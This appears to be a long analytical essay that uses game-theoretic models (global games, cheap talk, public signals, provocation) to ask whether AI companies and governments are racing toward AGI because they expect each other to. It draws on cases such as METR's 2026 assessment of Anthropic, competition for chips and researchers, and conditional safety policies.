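where F(c) is the probability that a player's cost is c or less. Take a player with cost c who expects everyone with a lower cost to race. If it holds back, its expected loss is F(c) × d. If it races, it pays c. When the condition holds, the fear of falling behind is enough at every step, and any μ above zero makes universal racing the only equilibrium. In our example F(c) × d is 1.25c, so it holds.

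The condition fails if too few players have low costs. Suppose that 1.25 per cent of players are still committed racers but all the others have costs between 40 and 80. A player with a cost of 40 then expects to lose only about 1.25 by holding back, so the committed racers give it no reason to race, and the same is true of players with higher costs. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a player who is sure that its rival will race does better by racing too. But restraint by everyone except the committed racers is now also an equilibrium.

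The chain also stops at players who would rather fall behind than race. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, include such players, whose costs exceed d. If costs in our example ran from 0 to 125, a fifth of players would hold back even against a racer. By the paper's formula, only 3.8 per cent of players would then race. The RAND model has no such players, since joining a race is always worthwhile.

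### Misread dangers and doubted motives

In a global game, tiny errors in the players' estimates can start the chain because those estimates are correlated. A country that sees little danger infers that its rival probably sees little too. When motives are independent, a player learns nothing about its rival's motives from its own, so starting the chain takes much wider uncertainty about the rival. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) later found conditions, covering both cases, under which the game has only one equilibrium.

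The two kinds of doubt can lead to different outcomes even with the same payoffs. In the one-shot RAND example, a country gains 16 by joining a race and loses c − 16 by starting one. Suppose c is now each country's private view of how much a race would harm it, independent of its rival's view and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. A fifth of countries are then committed racers. We calculate that a country can hold back if its c is above about 22, compared with a cutoff of 32 in the global game. But if the range ends at 60 instead of 80, every country races, even one whose c is 60.

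Disagreement about the danger and doubt about motives also need different remedies. Shared evidence about the dangers of AGI could settle the disagreement, but it would not reveal who would race regardless. Addressing doubt about motives requires information about the players, though information about one of them may be enough. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the contagion cannot occur if one player's preferences are common knowledge. In the main example, if everyone knew that one player's cost was above 2.3, that player could hold back, and so could any rival who was not a committed racer.

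Kydd's earlier paper, *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), modelled an arms race between states that were either greedy or sought only security. With just two kinds of state, there are no intermediate kinds through which fear can spread, so security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. If every ordinary player in our example had a cost of 40, each would race only if it thought there was at least a 39 per cent chance that its rival was a committed racer.

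In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh likewise divide AI firms into rational ones and a "crazy type" that never stops. We calculated the thresholds for the paper's illustrative numbers, with an average delay of two periods before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. If firms think a rival is less than about 9 per cent likely to be rational, then in every equilibrium they race until disaster strikes. Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping immediately and never stopping are both equilibria. Above 17 per cent, never stopping is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping can be an equilibrium even when firms strongly distrust each other because a continuing race in this example brings disaster after one period on average.

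A few committed racers are therefore most dangerous when the other players' willingness to race varies continuously, from almost committed to very reluctant. AI developers probably differ by degrees in how much they would give up to avoid a race, which is closer to Baliga and Sjöström's assumption than to Kydd's. But nobody has measured whether enough of them are near the committed end to set the rest racing.

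### Why the toughest and the mildest send the same message

If most players want restraint, they could try telling each other so. The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted in 1990 that this would work in a stag hunt. Each player wants its rival to hold back whether or not it plans to race itself, so it would promise restraint either way. An agreement to cooperate therefore "conveys no information about what the players will do" (Aumann, quoted in Charness, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000).

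Baliga and Sjöström accept that all players want their rival to hold back. They add that some players also badly want to know what the rival will do, so that they can do the same. In their equilibrium, both players say either "Hawk" or "Dove" before choosing. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing and bind nobody. In our example, the players divide as follows:

| Player | Cost of racing | Share | Message | Choice if both say Dove |
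|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 12.0 | 15% | Dove | Race |
| Fairly tough | 12.0 to 17.2 | 7% | Hawk | – |
| Mild | Above 17.2 | 78% | Dove | Hold back |

If both say Hawk, both hold back, because a committed racer would never say Hawk. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both race.

A player that says Dove has a 78 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, compared with 7 per cent if it says Hawk. A very tough player wants the higher chance so it can race alone, and a mild one wants it so both can hold back. Fairly tough players dislike both options. One with a cost of 14 would lose 15.9 on average if it said Dove and held back when its rival also said Dove, because the rival might be very tough. It would lose 13.2 if it said Dove and then raced. It loses 13.1 if it says Hawk, because it then always does what its rival does, and sometimes the rival also says Hawk and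 neither races.

This works without any committed racer having to admit being one. When the fairly tough players say Hawk, they leave a gap in toughness among those who say Dove, and that gap stops the fear from spreading. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race would be certain if the toughest players said Hawk and everyone else said Dove, because committed racers would admit what they are only if doing so made the rival more likely to hold back.

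Everyone in our example races without messages, but with messages both players hold back 62 per cent of the time. That figure rises to 85 per cent if only one player in 800 is a committed racer, and to 95 per cent if one in 8,000 is. However, messages also mean that mild players sometimes trust a rival who then races. With one committed racer in 80, a very tough player races alone against a mild one 23 per cent of the time. Baliga and Sjöström's historical example of such an insincere dove is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep.

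Talk can still fail because there is always another equilibrium in which players ignore the messages. It also fails if committed racers are common, since a mild player then has no reason to trust a Dove message.

### Who is the committed racer in AI?

The heads of AI companies tend to describe themselves as willing to hold back and someone else as unwilling. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI has economic and military value and there is no means of enforcement. The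 Treasury official who ruled out an American pause made the same prediction about China.

Foreign governments may have similar doubts about the United States. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers rivals who are unsure whether Washington would use powerful AI to threaten their survival. These rivals might not distinguish between the American government and American companies. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system had mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

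Amodei and the Treasury official expressed something close to certainty, whereas in Baliga and Sjöström's model a slight doubt grows into a race. That kind of contagion better explains a race between companies that mostly believe each other's good intentions. In July 2026, Axios reported that many people building AI in America thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. That report is consistent with contagion, but equally consistent with a prisoner's dilemma.

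Doubt about one developer would more easily affect the rest if there were more developers. In the version of our example where costs run from 0 to 125, only 3.8 per cent of players race. If each player instead faces four rivals, any one of which can leave it behind by racing, we calculate that 80 per cent race. The other 20 per cent are players who would hold back even against a rival they knew was racing.

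*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development. Both mild and very tough players would do this in Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium. The labs' endorsements are informative only if some labs would have had a reason to refuse. If every lab would have done so whatever it intended to do, Aumann's doubt applies, and the labs learned nothing about each other from the endorsements.

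Even a sincere message may not stay true. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the players' intentions never change, but Patell and Guest warn that a state's intentions can shift as its leaders change or as it gains power. They also warn that a state with aggressive aims could feign restraint until it had a decisive advantage. In Kydd's model, a state can show that it is peaceful more convincingly by not building weapons than by talking. Not building them must carry some military risk, or an aggressive state would do the same.

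### Evidence that would count against the model

If most developers would race even against a restrained rival, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither contagion nor talk affects the outcome much. Developers who think AGI is fairly safe might all be committed racers, since racing is the only equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model when risk is low. Hassabis and Amodei's remarks at Davos suggest otherwise, but they were cheap talk. If a developer turned down a mutual slowdown that it could verify, or sped up after confirming that its rivals had paused, that would be stronger evidence that it was a committed racer.

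The model would also be wrong about a developer that kept holding back while its rivals raced, because the fear would stop spreading at that developer. If developers tend to back down when they expect a rival to race, they are playing the game of chicken. Baliga and Sjöström note that uncertainty about motives can then promote peace, because a player tempted to race alone has to consider that its rival may be racing too.

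## What do public forecasts and announcements change?

In the models so far, each player forms its own view of AGI and guesses at its rivals' views. Real developers also read the same news. When a forecaster publishes a date for AGI, or a company announces how fast it is moving, each developer learns something about the technology and about what its rivals have read. Game theorists call such news a public signal. It affects behaviour more than an equally accurate private signal, because it helps a player predict both the facts and how others will respond to them.

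### Why everyone leans on the same news

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model people who want their actions to match the true state of the world and also to match everyone else's actions. The weight on the second aim is r, a number between 0 and 1. Each person sees a public signal of precision α and a private signal of precision β, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the signal's error. Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, people give it a weight of

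α / (α + β(1 − r)),

which is larger whenever r is above zero.

Suppose many labs each want to be ready when AGI arrives, but also when their rivals are. A public forecast gives 2029, while one lab's own evidence, which is just as precise, points to 2033. If the lab ignored its rivals, it would plan for 2031. If r, the weight it puts on matching its rivals, is 0.75, it gives the forecast a weight of 80 per cent and plans for late 2029. Errors in private evidence largely cancel out across the labs, but an error in the forecast shifts all their plans in the same direction. If the forecast is two years too early, the labs' plans are on average 1.6 years too early, compared with one year if each lab cared only about when AGI arrives.

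Each lab in this example is right to follow the forecast, given that the others do. Morris and Shin note that governments already worry about this problem with economic statistics. Australia began publishing its trade balance quarterly instead of monthly because officials thought errors in the monthly figures were making financial markets too volatile. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, find the same sensitivity to public information in a broad class of games with strategic complements. In a game of chicken, where players want to do the opposite of their rivals, public news should not have this extra influence.

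Morris and Shin conclude that more precise public information can be harmful if people also have good private information. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that their model is "actually pro transparency". The formula gives his reply considerable support. By our calculation, a slightly more precise public signal does harm only if α is less than β(1 − r)(2r − 1), which is never more than an eighth of β. The public signal's typical error would therefore have to be at least 2.8 times the private one's. A public signal that is at least as precise as each private one is always better than none.

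For AGI, then, a lot depends on how much more the labs know than outside forecasters do. But the model also assumes that matching other people has no value to society, since one person's gain from it is another's loss. With AGI, everyone is safer if the labs all hold back and less safe if they all race, so neither side's conclusion applies directly.

### A hundred confirmations are not enough

Instead of relying on public news, two governments might tell each other privately what they know. In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to show how badly this can fail. We put the RAND example's payoffs into his game.

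Suppose the shared cost of a race, c, is equally likely to be 10 or 24. If c is 10, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If c is 24, both countries would hold back if each were at least 67 per cent confident that the other would. Only country A learns the value of c. If it is 24, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

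If B receives nothing, c is almost certainly 10, so B races. Suppose instead that c is 24 and A gets no reply. A's message is slightly more likely to have been lost (50.25 per cent) than B's reply, because the reply could be lost only if the message had arrived. A is therefore less than 50 per cent confident that B will hold back. It needs to be 67 per cent confident to hold back itself, so it races. B can work this out. If B received the first message but heard nothing after its reply, it is slightly more likely than not that A never got the reply and is racing, so B races too. The same argument applies after each further message, however reliable the network is, unless it is perfect. Even after a hundred messages, when both countries know that c is 24, and know that the other knows, through a hundred layers, both still race.

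Mutual restraint is easier to reach if the danger is greater. If c were either 10 or 40, A would need only 40 per cent confidence, and both countries could hold back as soon as the first message got through. An announcement that both countries watch together replaces the whole chain of messages and makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. But a public statement creates common knowledge only of what was said. After the leading labs endorsed slower development in September 2026, each knew that the others had heard its endorsement, but not whether they believed it.

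### How precise news brings both outcomes back

In a global game, small private errors can leave the players with only one outcome. Morris and Shin note that this holds only if private information is accurate enough relative to public information. The usual illustration is a regime that falls if the share of people who attack it is at least θ, its strength. If people have a public signal of θ with precision α and private signals with precision β, there is always a single equilibrium if

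α / √β ≤ √(2π), or about 2.5.

To derive this, let θ* be the strength of the strongest regime that falls. Combining the condition for a successful attack with the condition for a person to be indifferent about joining gives √β × Φ⁻¹(θ*) − αθ* = K, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and K depends on the public signal and the cost of attacking. As θ* rises, √β × Φ⁻¹(θ*) grows at a rate of at least √(2π) × √β, while αθ* grows at a rate of α. If the first always grows at least as fast as the second, only one θ* solves the equation. Otherwise there can be three solutions, and whether the regime falls can depend on what people expect.

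If private signals have a typical error of 0.1, for example, a public signal can bring back several equilibria only if its typical error is below 0.2. If the private error falls to 0.05, the public signal's limit falls to 0.14. Accurate private signals can sustain a single outcome because they keep each player unsure of where it stands relative to the others. Accurate public news can allow several outcomes because it gives players a common starting point.

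The RAND example behaves in the same way. When c is 24, private error makes both countries race even though restraint would be stable if they shared the facts. Suppose a public report puts c at 24. By our calculation, countries that also estimate c at 24 can then hold back in equilibrium if the report is accurate enough:

| Typical error of each private estimate | Restraint is possible if the public report's typical error is below |
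|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.78 |
| 1.0 | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 |

The report is useful because both countries have read it, so it does not have to be more accurate than their own estimates. It makes restraint possible but cannot guarantee it, since mutual racing is still an equilibrium.

Precise public news of a greater danger could make a race possible. If c is 40 and both countries have held back because of their reasoning from private estimates, a precise public report of 40 makes racing an equilibrium again. A country that expects its rival to race gains 16 by racing too, and it can no longer suppose that the rival may have seen an estimate high enough to make it hold back.

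| Shared cost c | What countries do with private estimates | What precise public news adds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 16 | Race | Nothing |
| 16 to 32 | Race out of fear | Restraint becomes possible |
| Above 32 | Hold back | Racing becomes possible |

Financial markets, like forecasters, can produce public signals. *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) adds a financial market to a coordination game. The publicly visible asset price combines many people's private information, so it becomes more accurate as that information improves. Even very accurate information therefore need not lead the players to a single outcome. In the regime example, suppose that the price's typical error is always twice as large as each person's. With private errors of 0.1, the ratio α/√β is just below its limit, and there is still one equilibrium. With private errors of 0.05, the ratio is 5, twice the limit,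 and there can be several equilibria. The price itself can then take more than one value given the same facts.

Angeletos and Werning get similar results when people observe each other's actions instead of a price. This is closer to AI, where developers watch each other's releases, benchmark records and orders for computing power. A record score is evidence of what the technology can do and of how hard a rival is trying. Developers who follow each other this closely may be less likely to settle on one predictable outcome, and more exposed to sudden shifts in sentiment, than developers who know little about each other.

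### Provocation by a third party

Some people who make public statements want a race. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), add a provocateur to their earlier model of two players who doubt each other's motives. The provocateur wants player A to be aggressive and player B to back down, and everyone knows this. The provocateur also knows A's true cost of racing, which B does not, and can act only by making a public statement. The paper's real-world example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada.

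The provocation has an effect because the provocateur speaks up only when A is a waverer, who would hold back if left alone but will race if it expects B to. B knows this, so when it hears a provocation it expects A to race, and races too unless it would rather fall behind than race. A expects this reaction, so it races.

We can quantify this using the version of the previous section's example in which costs range from 0 to 125 and a fifth of players would hold back even against an opponent who races.

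| | A races | B races | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No provocateur exists | 4% | 4% | 92% |
| The provocateur speaks | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| The provocateur stays silent | 46% | 37% | 34% |

The last row is surprising. When the provocateur stays silent, B can infer that A is not a waverer, so A must be either much tougher or much milder. B then has more reason to fear that A is tough, so B becomes more aggressive, and A reacts to that. The provocateur speaks about a third of the time in this example, so the overall chance that both players hold back falls from 92 to 23 per cent. Every type of player A and B, even the most aggressive, would be better off without the provocateur, because they all want their rival to hold back.

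Baliga and Sjöström also find that a pacifist could achieve nothing by public statements in a game of this kind. A pacifist would always send whichever message calmed both sides, so the message carries no information about A. This result is discouraging for people who campaign for a slower pace, but it covers only statements about what a player is like. A campaigner who presents evidence that AGI is dangerous can still change both players' beliefs about the danger.

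In the AGI case, the provocateur might be an adviser or executive who wants Washington to race and knows how close it is to doing so. A public call for a national sprint would alarm Beijing if officials there took it as a sign that Washington was about to agree. They might instead dismiss it as one person's opinion, and the model always has an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the provocateur. Ignoring a provocation is harder for a leader who would look weak for doing so, and Baliga and Sjöström show that if reacting brings enough popularity, the peaceful equilibrium disappears.

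### Near, dangerous or both

Public forecasts of AGI usually present it as both near and dangerous. In his 2024 essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that it posed grave risks. The AI Futures Project made both claims in AI 2027, a scenario it published in April 2025. The scenario describes a race between the United States and China with two possible endings, one in which the race continues and AI kills everyone, and another in which the leading developer slows down.

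The two messages push in different directions. In the RAND game with many rounds, the first raises h, the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, and the second raises c. Suppose that governments start with an h of 4 per cent and a c of 10, and then read a forecast. By our calculation, the result depends on which message they absorb:

| What both governments conclude | h | c | Loss from racing alone | Gain from joining a race | Result |
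|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 4% | 10 | 1.7 | 1.6 | Restraint is narrowly the better bet |
| AGI is near | 30% | 10 | −0.4 | 5.5 | Racing is the only equilibrium |
| AGI is near and fairly dangerous | 30% | 20 | 2.6 | 5.5 | Racing is the better bet |
| AGI is near and very dangerous | 30% | 40 | 8.6 | 5.5 | Restraint is the better bet |
| AGI is dangerous | 4% | 40 | 2.9 | 1.6 | Restraint is the better bet |

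With h at 30 per cent, c must rise to about 30 before restraint is the better bet again. So a forecast that convinces readers of the date but only half convinces them of the danger makes a race more likely, even if its author meant it as a warning.

Each government must also guess which message the other took in. An American official who finds the danger convincing may suspect that Chinese officials noticed only the predicted date, and that suspicion gives the official a reason to race. The date spreads more easily than the argument for the danger because it fits in a headline and the argument usually doesn't.

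Forecasters also change their minds. By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project had updated its model to put full automation of coding some years later than the group had expected in April. A correction like this undoes the effect of a famous forecast only if it becomes about as widely known. Readers of the correction can update their own views at once, but if they aren't sure that their rivals have read it, or that their rivals know they have read it, they may have to keep acting as if the old date stood.

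### What Anthropic withheld

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the clearest recent case of a public signal about the pace of AI. METR found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, but METR could disclose that it had done so. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up.

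Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A rival would most want this information, and a reader would need it to check the conclusion. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

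That judgment was quite uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the METR team was not unanimous. But the description on AP's (2026) story left out the restriction to well-specified tasks and said only that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. In Morris and Shin's model, people give a figure like this more weight than its accuracy justifies. A rival whose own evidence pointed to 1.3 would still have to plan for competitors who had read that Anthropic was moving twice as fast.

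Anthropic had already given different readers different signals. In the public version of its August risk report, it put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that it was plausible the company exceeded it. According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

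Rivals could still learn that Anthropic had sped up, although the redactions hid how. In explaining the redactions, Anthropic even confirmed that the missing details would be useful to them. A rival that had been unsure whether to put more money into automating its research now had a reason to, and knew that other rivals had the same reason. Withholding the methods may still have slowed them down. In Gan's calibration, most of a close follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader.

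A company might withhold such details either to slow the whole industry down or to protect its own lead, so we can't infer the motive from the redactions. In a post reported by the Associated Press, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave both kinds of reason, saying that the details were commercially valuable and could help competitors.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, then asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced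 concerns that AI companies were putting competition with each other before public safety.

Byrne's second request, for a confidential copy, is harder to refuse for the stated reason. The copy would not help other developers unless it leaked, and it would do little to coordinate them because they would not know what was in it. It would let someone outside the company and METR check the figure that people are reacting to.

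In Gan's model, the race slows if every company publishes its findings immediately, which is an argument for going much further. Anthropic could not produce that result alone. If it published while its rivals kept their findings secret, it would give away its lead, and they would have as much reason to hurry as before.

### The case for and against publishing

In 2018, long before these forecasts, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race was dangerous even if no race was under way, because it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder. Ó hÉigeartaigh later found that the evidence did not show China racing to AGI. This strengthened the concern, since the word "race" then described something that had not happened and might help start one.

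The word "race" conveys no information about the technology. It can still work as a public signal, as sunspots do in Diamond and Dybvig's account of bank runs, if each player takes it as a sign of how the others see their situation. This requires two equilibria. In a prisoner's dilemma, changing the vocabulary would not change what anyone does. It would also have little effect where good private information has already settled the outcome. The critics of race language therefore have the strongest argument if each developer would hold back provided the others did, and if developers learn about each other mainly from public sources.

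The objection to publishing short timelines is stronger, because a forecast can change the payoffs as well as expectations. If the prize outweighs the danger, a believable forecast of early AGI may be enough to turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Withholding forecasts doesn't keep the information from the people most able to race, because the labs know how fast their own models are improving. It mostly leaves governments, safety researchers and the public uninformed. Silence can also cause alarm. If forecasters suddenly stopped publishing dates, readers might conclude that AGI was very close.

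The models also provide a less familiar argument for publishing evidence of danger. When c is between 16 and 32 in the RAND example, countries that rely on private estimates race anyway. Good public evidence of the danger cannot make that outcome worse, and it is one of the few things that could make restraint possible. When c is above 32, the same evidence could undermine existing restraint. Anyone who thinks a race is already under way should therefore be more willing to publish such evidence than someone who thinks the players are still holding back.

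That argument applies to warnings about AGI's danger, but not to predictions of when it will arrive. A forecaster who publishes both could reduce the harm by presenting the evidence for the danger as prominently as the predicted year, in a form that a sceptical rival can check. Readers will discount a warning without evidence from someone known to want a slowdown, since that person would have issued it whether or not the evidence supported it.

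## Are AI companies racing because they expect each other to?

AI companies compete to get computing power, hire researchers and build the most capable models. Their reasons for following rivals differ between these contests. The contest for computing power most resembles a bank run, because supply is limited and companies have to order before they know how much they will need.

### A queue for chips and power

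Training and running large models takes advanced chips, electricity and sites connected to the grid. A handful of manufacturers make the chips and the memory they use, and a new grid connection can take years. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines for power stations, sells reservations for production slots.

Suppose five developers each expect to need 20 units of capacity next year, and suppliers can make 120. A developer that waits until it knows how much it needs can order exactly that amount. One that orders now asks for 30 to be safe, and may pay for units it never uses. Suppliers fill early orders first and share the rest among the developers that waited. We chose these numbers for illustration.

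| Rivals that order early | Left for each developer that waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | Wait |
| 1 | 22.5 | Wait |
| 2 | 20 | Wait |
| 3 | 15 | Order early |
| 4 | 0 | Order early |

If all five wait, each gets what it needs. If all five order early, the first four get 30 each and the last gets nothing, even though there was enough for everyone. Both outcomes are equilibria, as in Diamond's bank example.

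A rival's orders can also discourage a developer by pushing up prices, which makes the next data centre less profitable. A large enough lead in capacity might persuade a smaller company to give up. The biggest companies have not reacted that way so far. In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion between them that year, mostly on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the national security specialist Connor Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027. Anthropic alone disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments in a November 2026 securities filing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

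Executives often justify such sums by saying that spending too little would be worse than spending too much. Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Part of his reason was that Google could find other uses for spare data centres, which had nothing to do with rivals. That same month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told Bloomberg that companies might well be overbuilding, but that each was acting rationally because the alternative was to fall behind in the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years.

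Zuckerberg's argument depends on what other companies do. Suppose a company loses 1 unit if it builds too much and 4 units if it builds too little, because rivals with more capacity take its customers. It should then build if it thinks the chance of a boom is above 20 per cent. If no rivals were building, a company that built too little would lose much less, perhaps 0.5 units, and it should build only if the chance is above 67 per cent. A company that puts the chance at 40 per cent would therefore build if its rivals did and hold off if they didn't.

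### Or are customers simply asking for more?

The main rival explanation is that companies buy computing power to meet customer demand. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose from $1.4 billion in 2025 to $17 billion in 2026, according to Fortune. The company also made an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company that pays extra for capacity at short notice probably has more demand than it planned for.

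But present demand cannot explain the long-term commitments. At the third-quarter rate, $895 billion is about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue, so the company must expect to grow much more. Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for the revenue it might have in a few years and that revenue came even a year late.

Orders based on expectations about AI also look like customer demand to the supplier. In January 2026, Microsoft reported $625 billion of contracted future business, about 45 per cent of it from OpenAI. OpenAI was buying partly because of what it expected AI to become, so Microsoft's order book is not independent evidence that the expectation was right.

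Customer demand probably explains most of the capacity that companies use today, and fear of rivals helps explain why they order so much so early. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each factor contributes. One test would be whether a company with full order books still cut its plans after its rivals cut theirs.

A company that orders a large number of chips can use them to serve customers or do safety research instead of racing towards AGI. But it has to pay for them either way, and large fixed payments make it harder to delay a product that would bring in money.

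### Researchers and the expected winner

Much of a senior researcher's pay comes in shares. For example, a package of shares might be worth $50 million if the company wins the race and nothing if it loses. Its expected value is then $30 million at a company with a 60 per cent chance of winning and $10 million at one with a 20 per cent chance, so the second company would have to add $20 million in cash to match the first. This gives researchers a reason to join whichever company they expect to win, and by joining it they improve its chances.

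Bidding in 2025 reached about that scale. In June, Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta also invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence group. Meta's bidding gave OpenAI more reason to bid too. After several researchers left for Meta, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told the remaining staff that the company was reviewing their pay.

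It is less clear whether researchers mostly join the company expected to win. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, even though OpenAI was then much larger. In January 2026, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two founders of the start-up Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI. Their move fits the pattern better, though people leave young companies for many reasons.

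Bidding for researchers has a smaller effect on the date of AGI than ordering chips. High chip prices eventually lead suppliers to make more chips, but training a researcher takes years, so in the short run the companies mostly pay more for the same people. Bidding still speeds up AI research if it draws people out of universities or safety work, or brings together people who work better as a team.

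Competition for staff can also favour restraint. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this dynamic but worries that candidates may name a practice only because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much recruits care about it. Even then, a company that adopted the practice would have done so because it expected researchers to care.

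Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that by November 2026, Anthropic had shifted dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security and safeguards instead of core capabilities. It was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. A company that only wanted to sound cautious would be unlikely to reassign those leads.

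### Releases, testing and conditional promises

AI companies react to each other's models. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to "pull up some releases". In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, he declared a "code red" and moved staff from other projects to ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later.

A company that already has a model can release it earlier without developing it faster, but doing so leaves less time for testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from months, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure.

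A few companies have written their reactions to rivals into their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such commitments made little sense for one company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

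A conditional promise can help keep companies careful, because a company that relaxes its safeguards can expect the others to follow, which would remove its advantage. But it can also spread carelessness, because if one company determined to race releases a dangerous model, a second may relax its safeguards, which gives a third grounds to do the same. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether they apply.

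AI companies learn a lot about their rivals from releases. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model of pacing to companies whose newest systems stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A longer hidden period lets a company build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. A company that delays a release for safety while continuing its internal research may therefore make its rivals more nervous, unless they have another way of knowing what it is doing.

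### A run in the other direction

If companies spend because they expect AGI to be profitable, and lenders lend because they expect companies to keep spending, a loss of confidence could also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a developer asks ten lenders for $10 billion each. If it raises enough to finish its project, each lender gets back $12 billion, a gain of $2 billion. If it doesn't, each gets back $6 billion, a loss of $4 billion. A lender should therefore lend only if it is more than two-thirds sure that enough of the others will.

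The next table applies the rule from the theory of global games that a lender with no idea what the others will do treats every possible split among them as equally likely. The figures are again our own.

| Money the project needs | Other lenders required, out of nine | Chance that enough of them lend | Unsure lender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 2 | 80% | Lend |
| $40 billion | 3 | 70% | Lend |
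| $50 billion | 4 | 60% | Refuse |
| $80 billion | 7 | 30% | Refuse |

The project is equally good in every row. A developer is vulnerable to a run if it needs most of its lenders, but not if it can manage with a few. Alphabet resembles the top row because it pays for much of its building from its own profits. Companies that need new money each year to meet existing commitments are closer to the bottom row.

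Investors lost some confidence in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, leaving it about 12 per cent below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Some of those worries are about what the investments are worth, and others are about whether people will keep paying for them.

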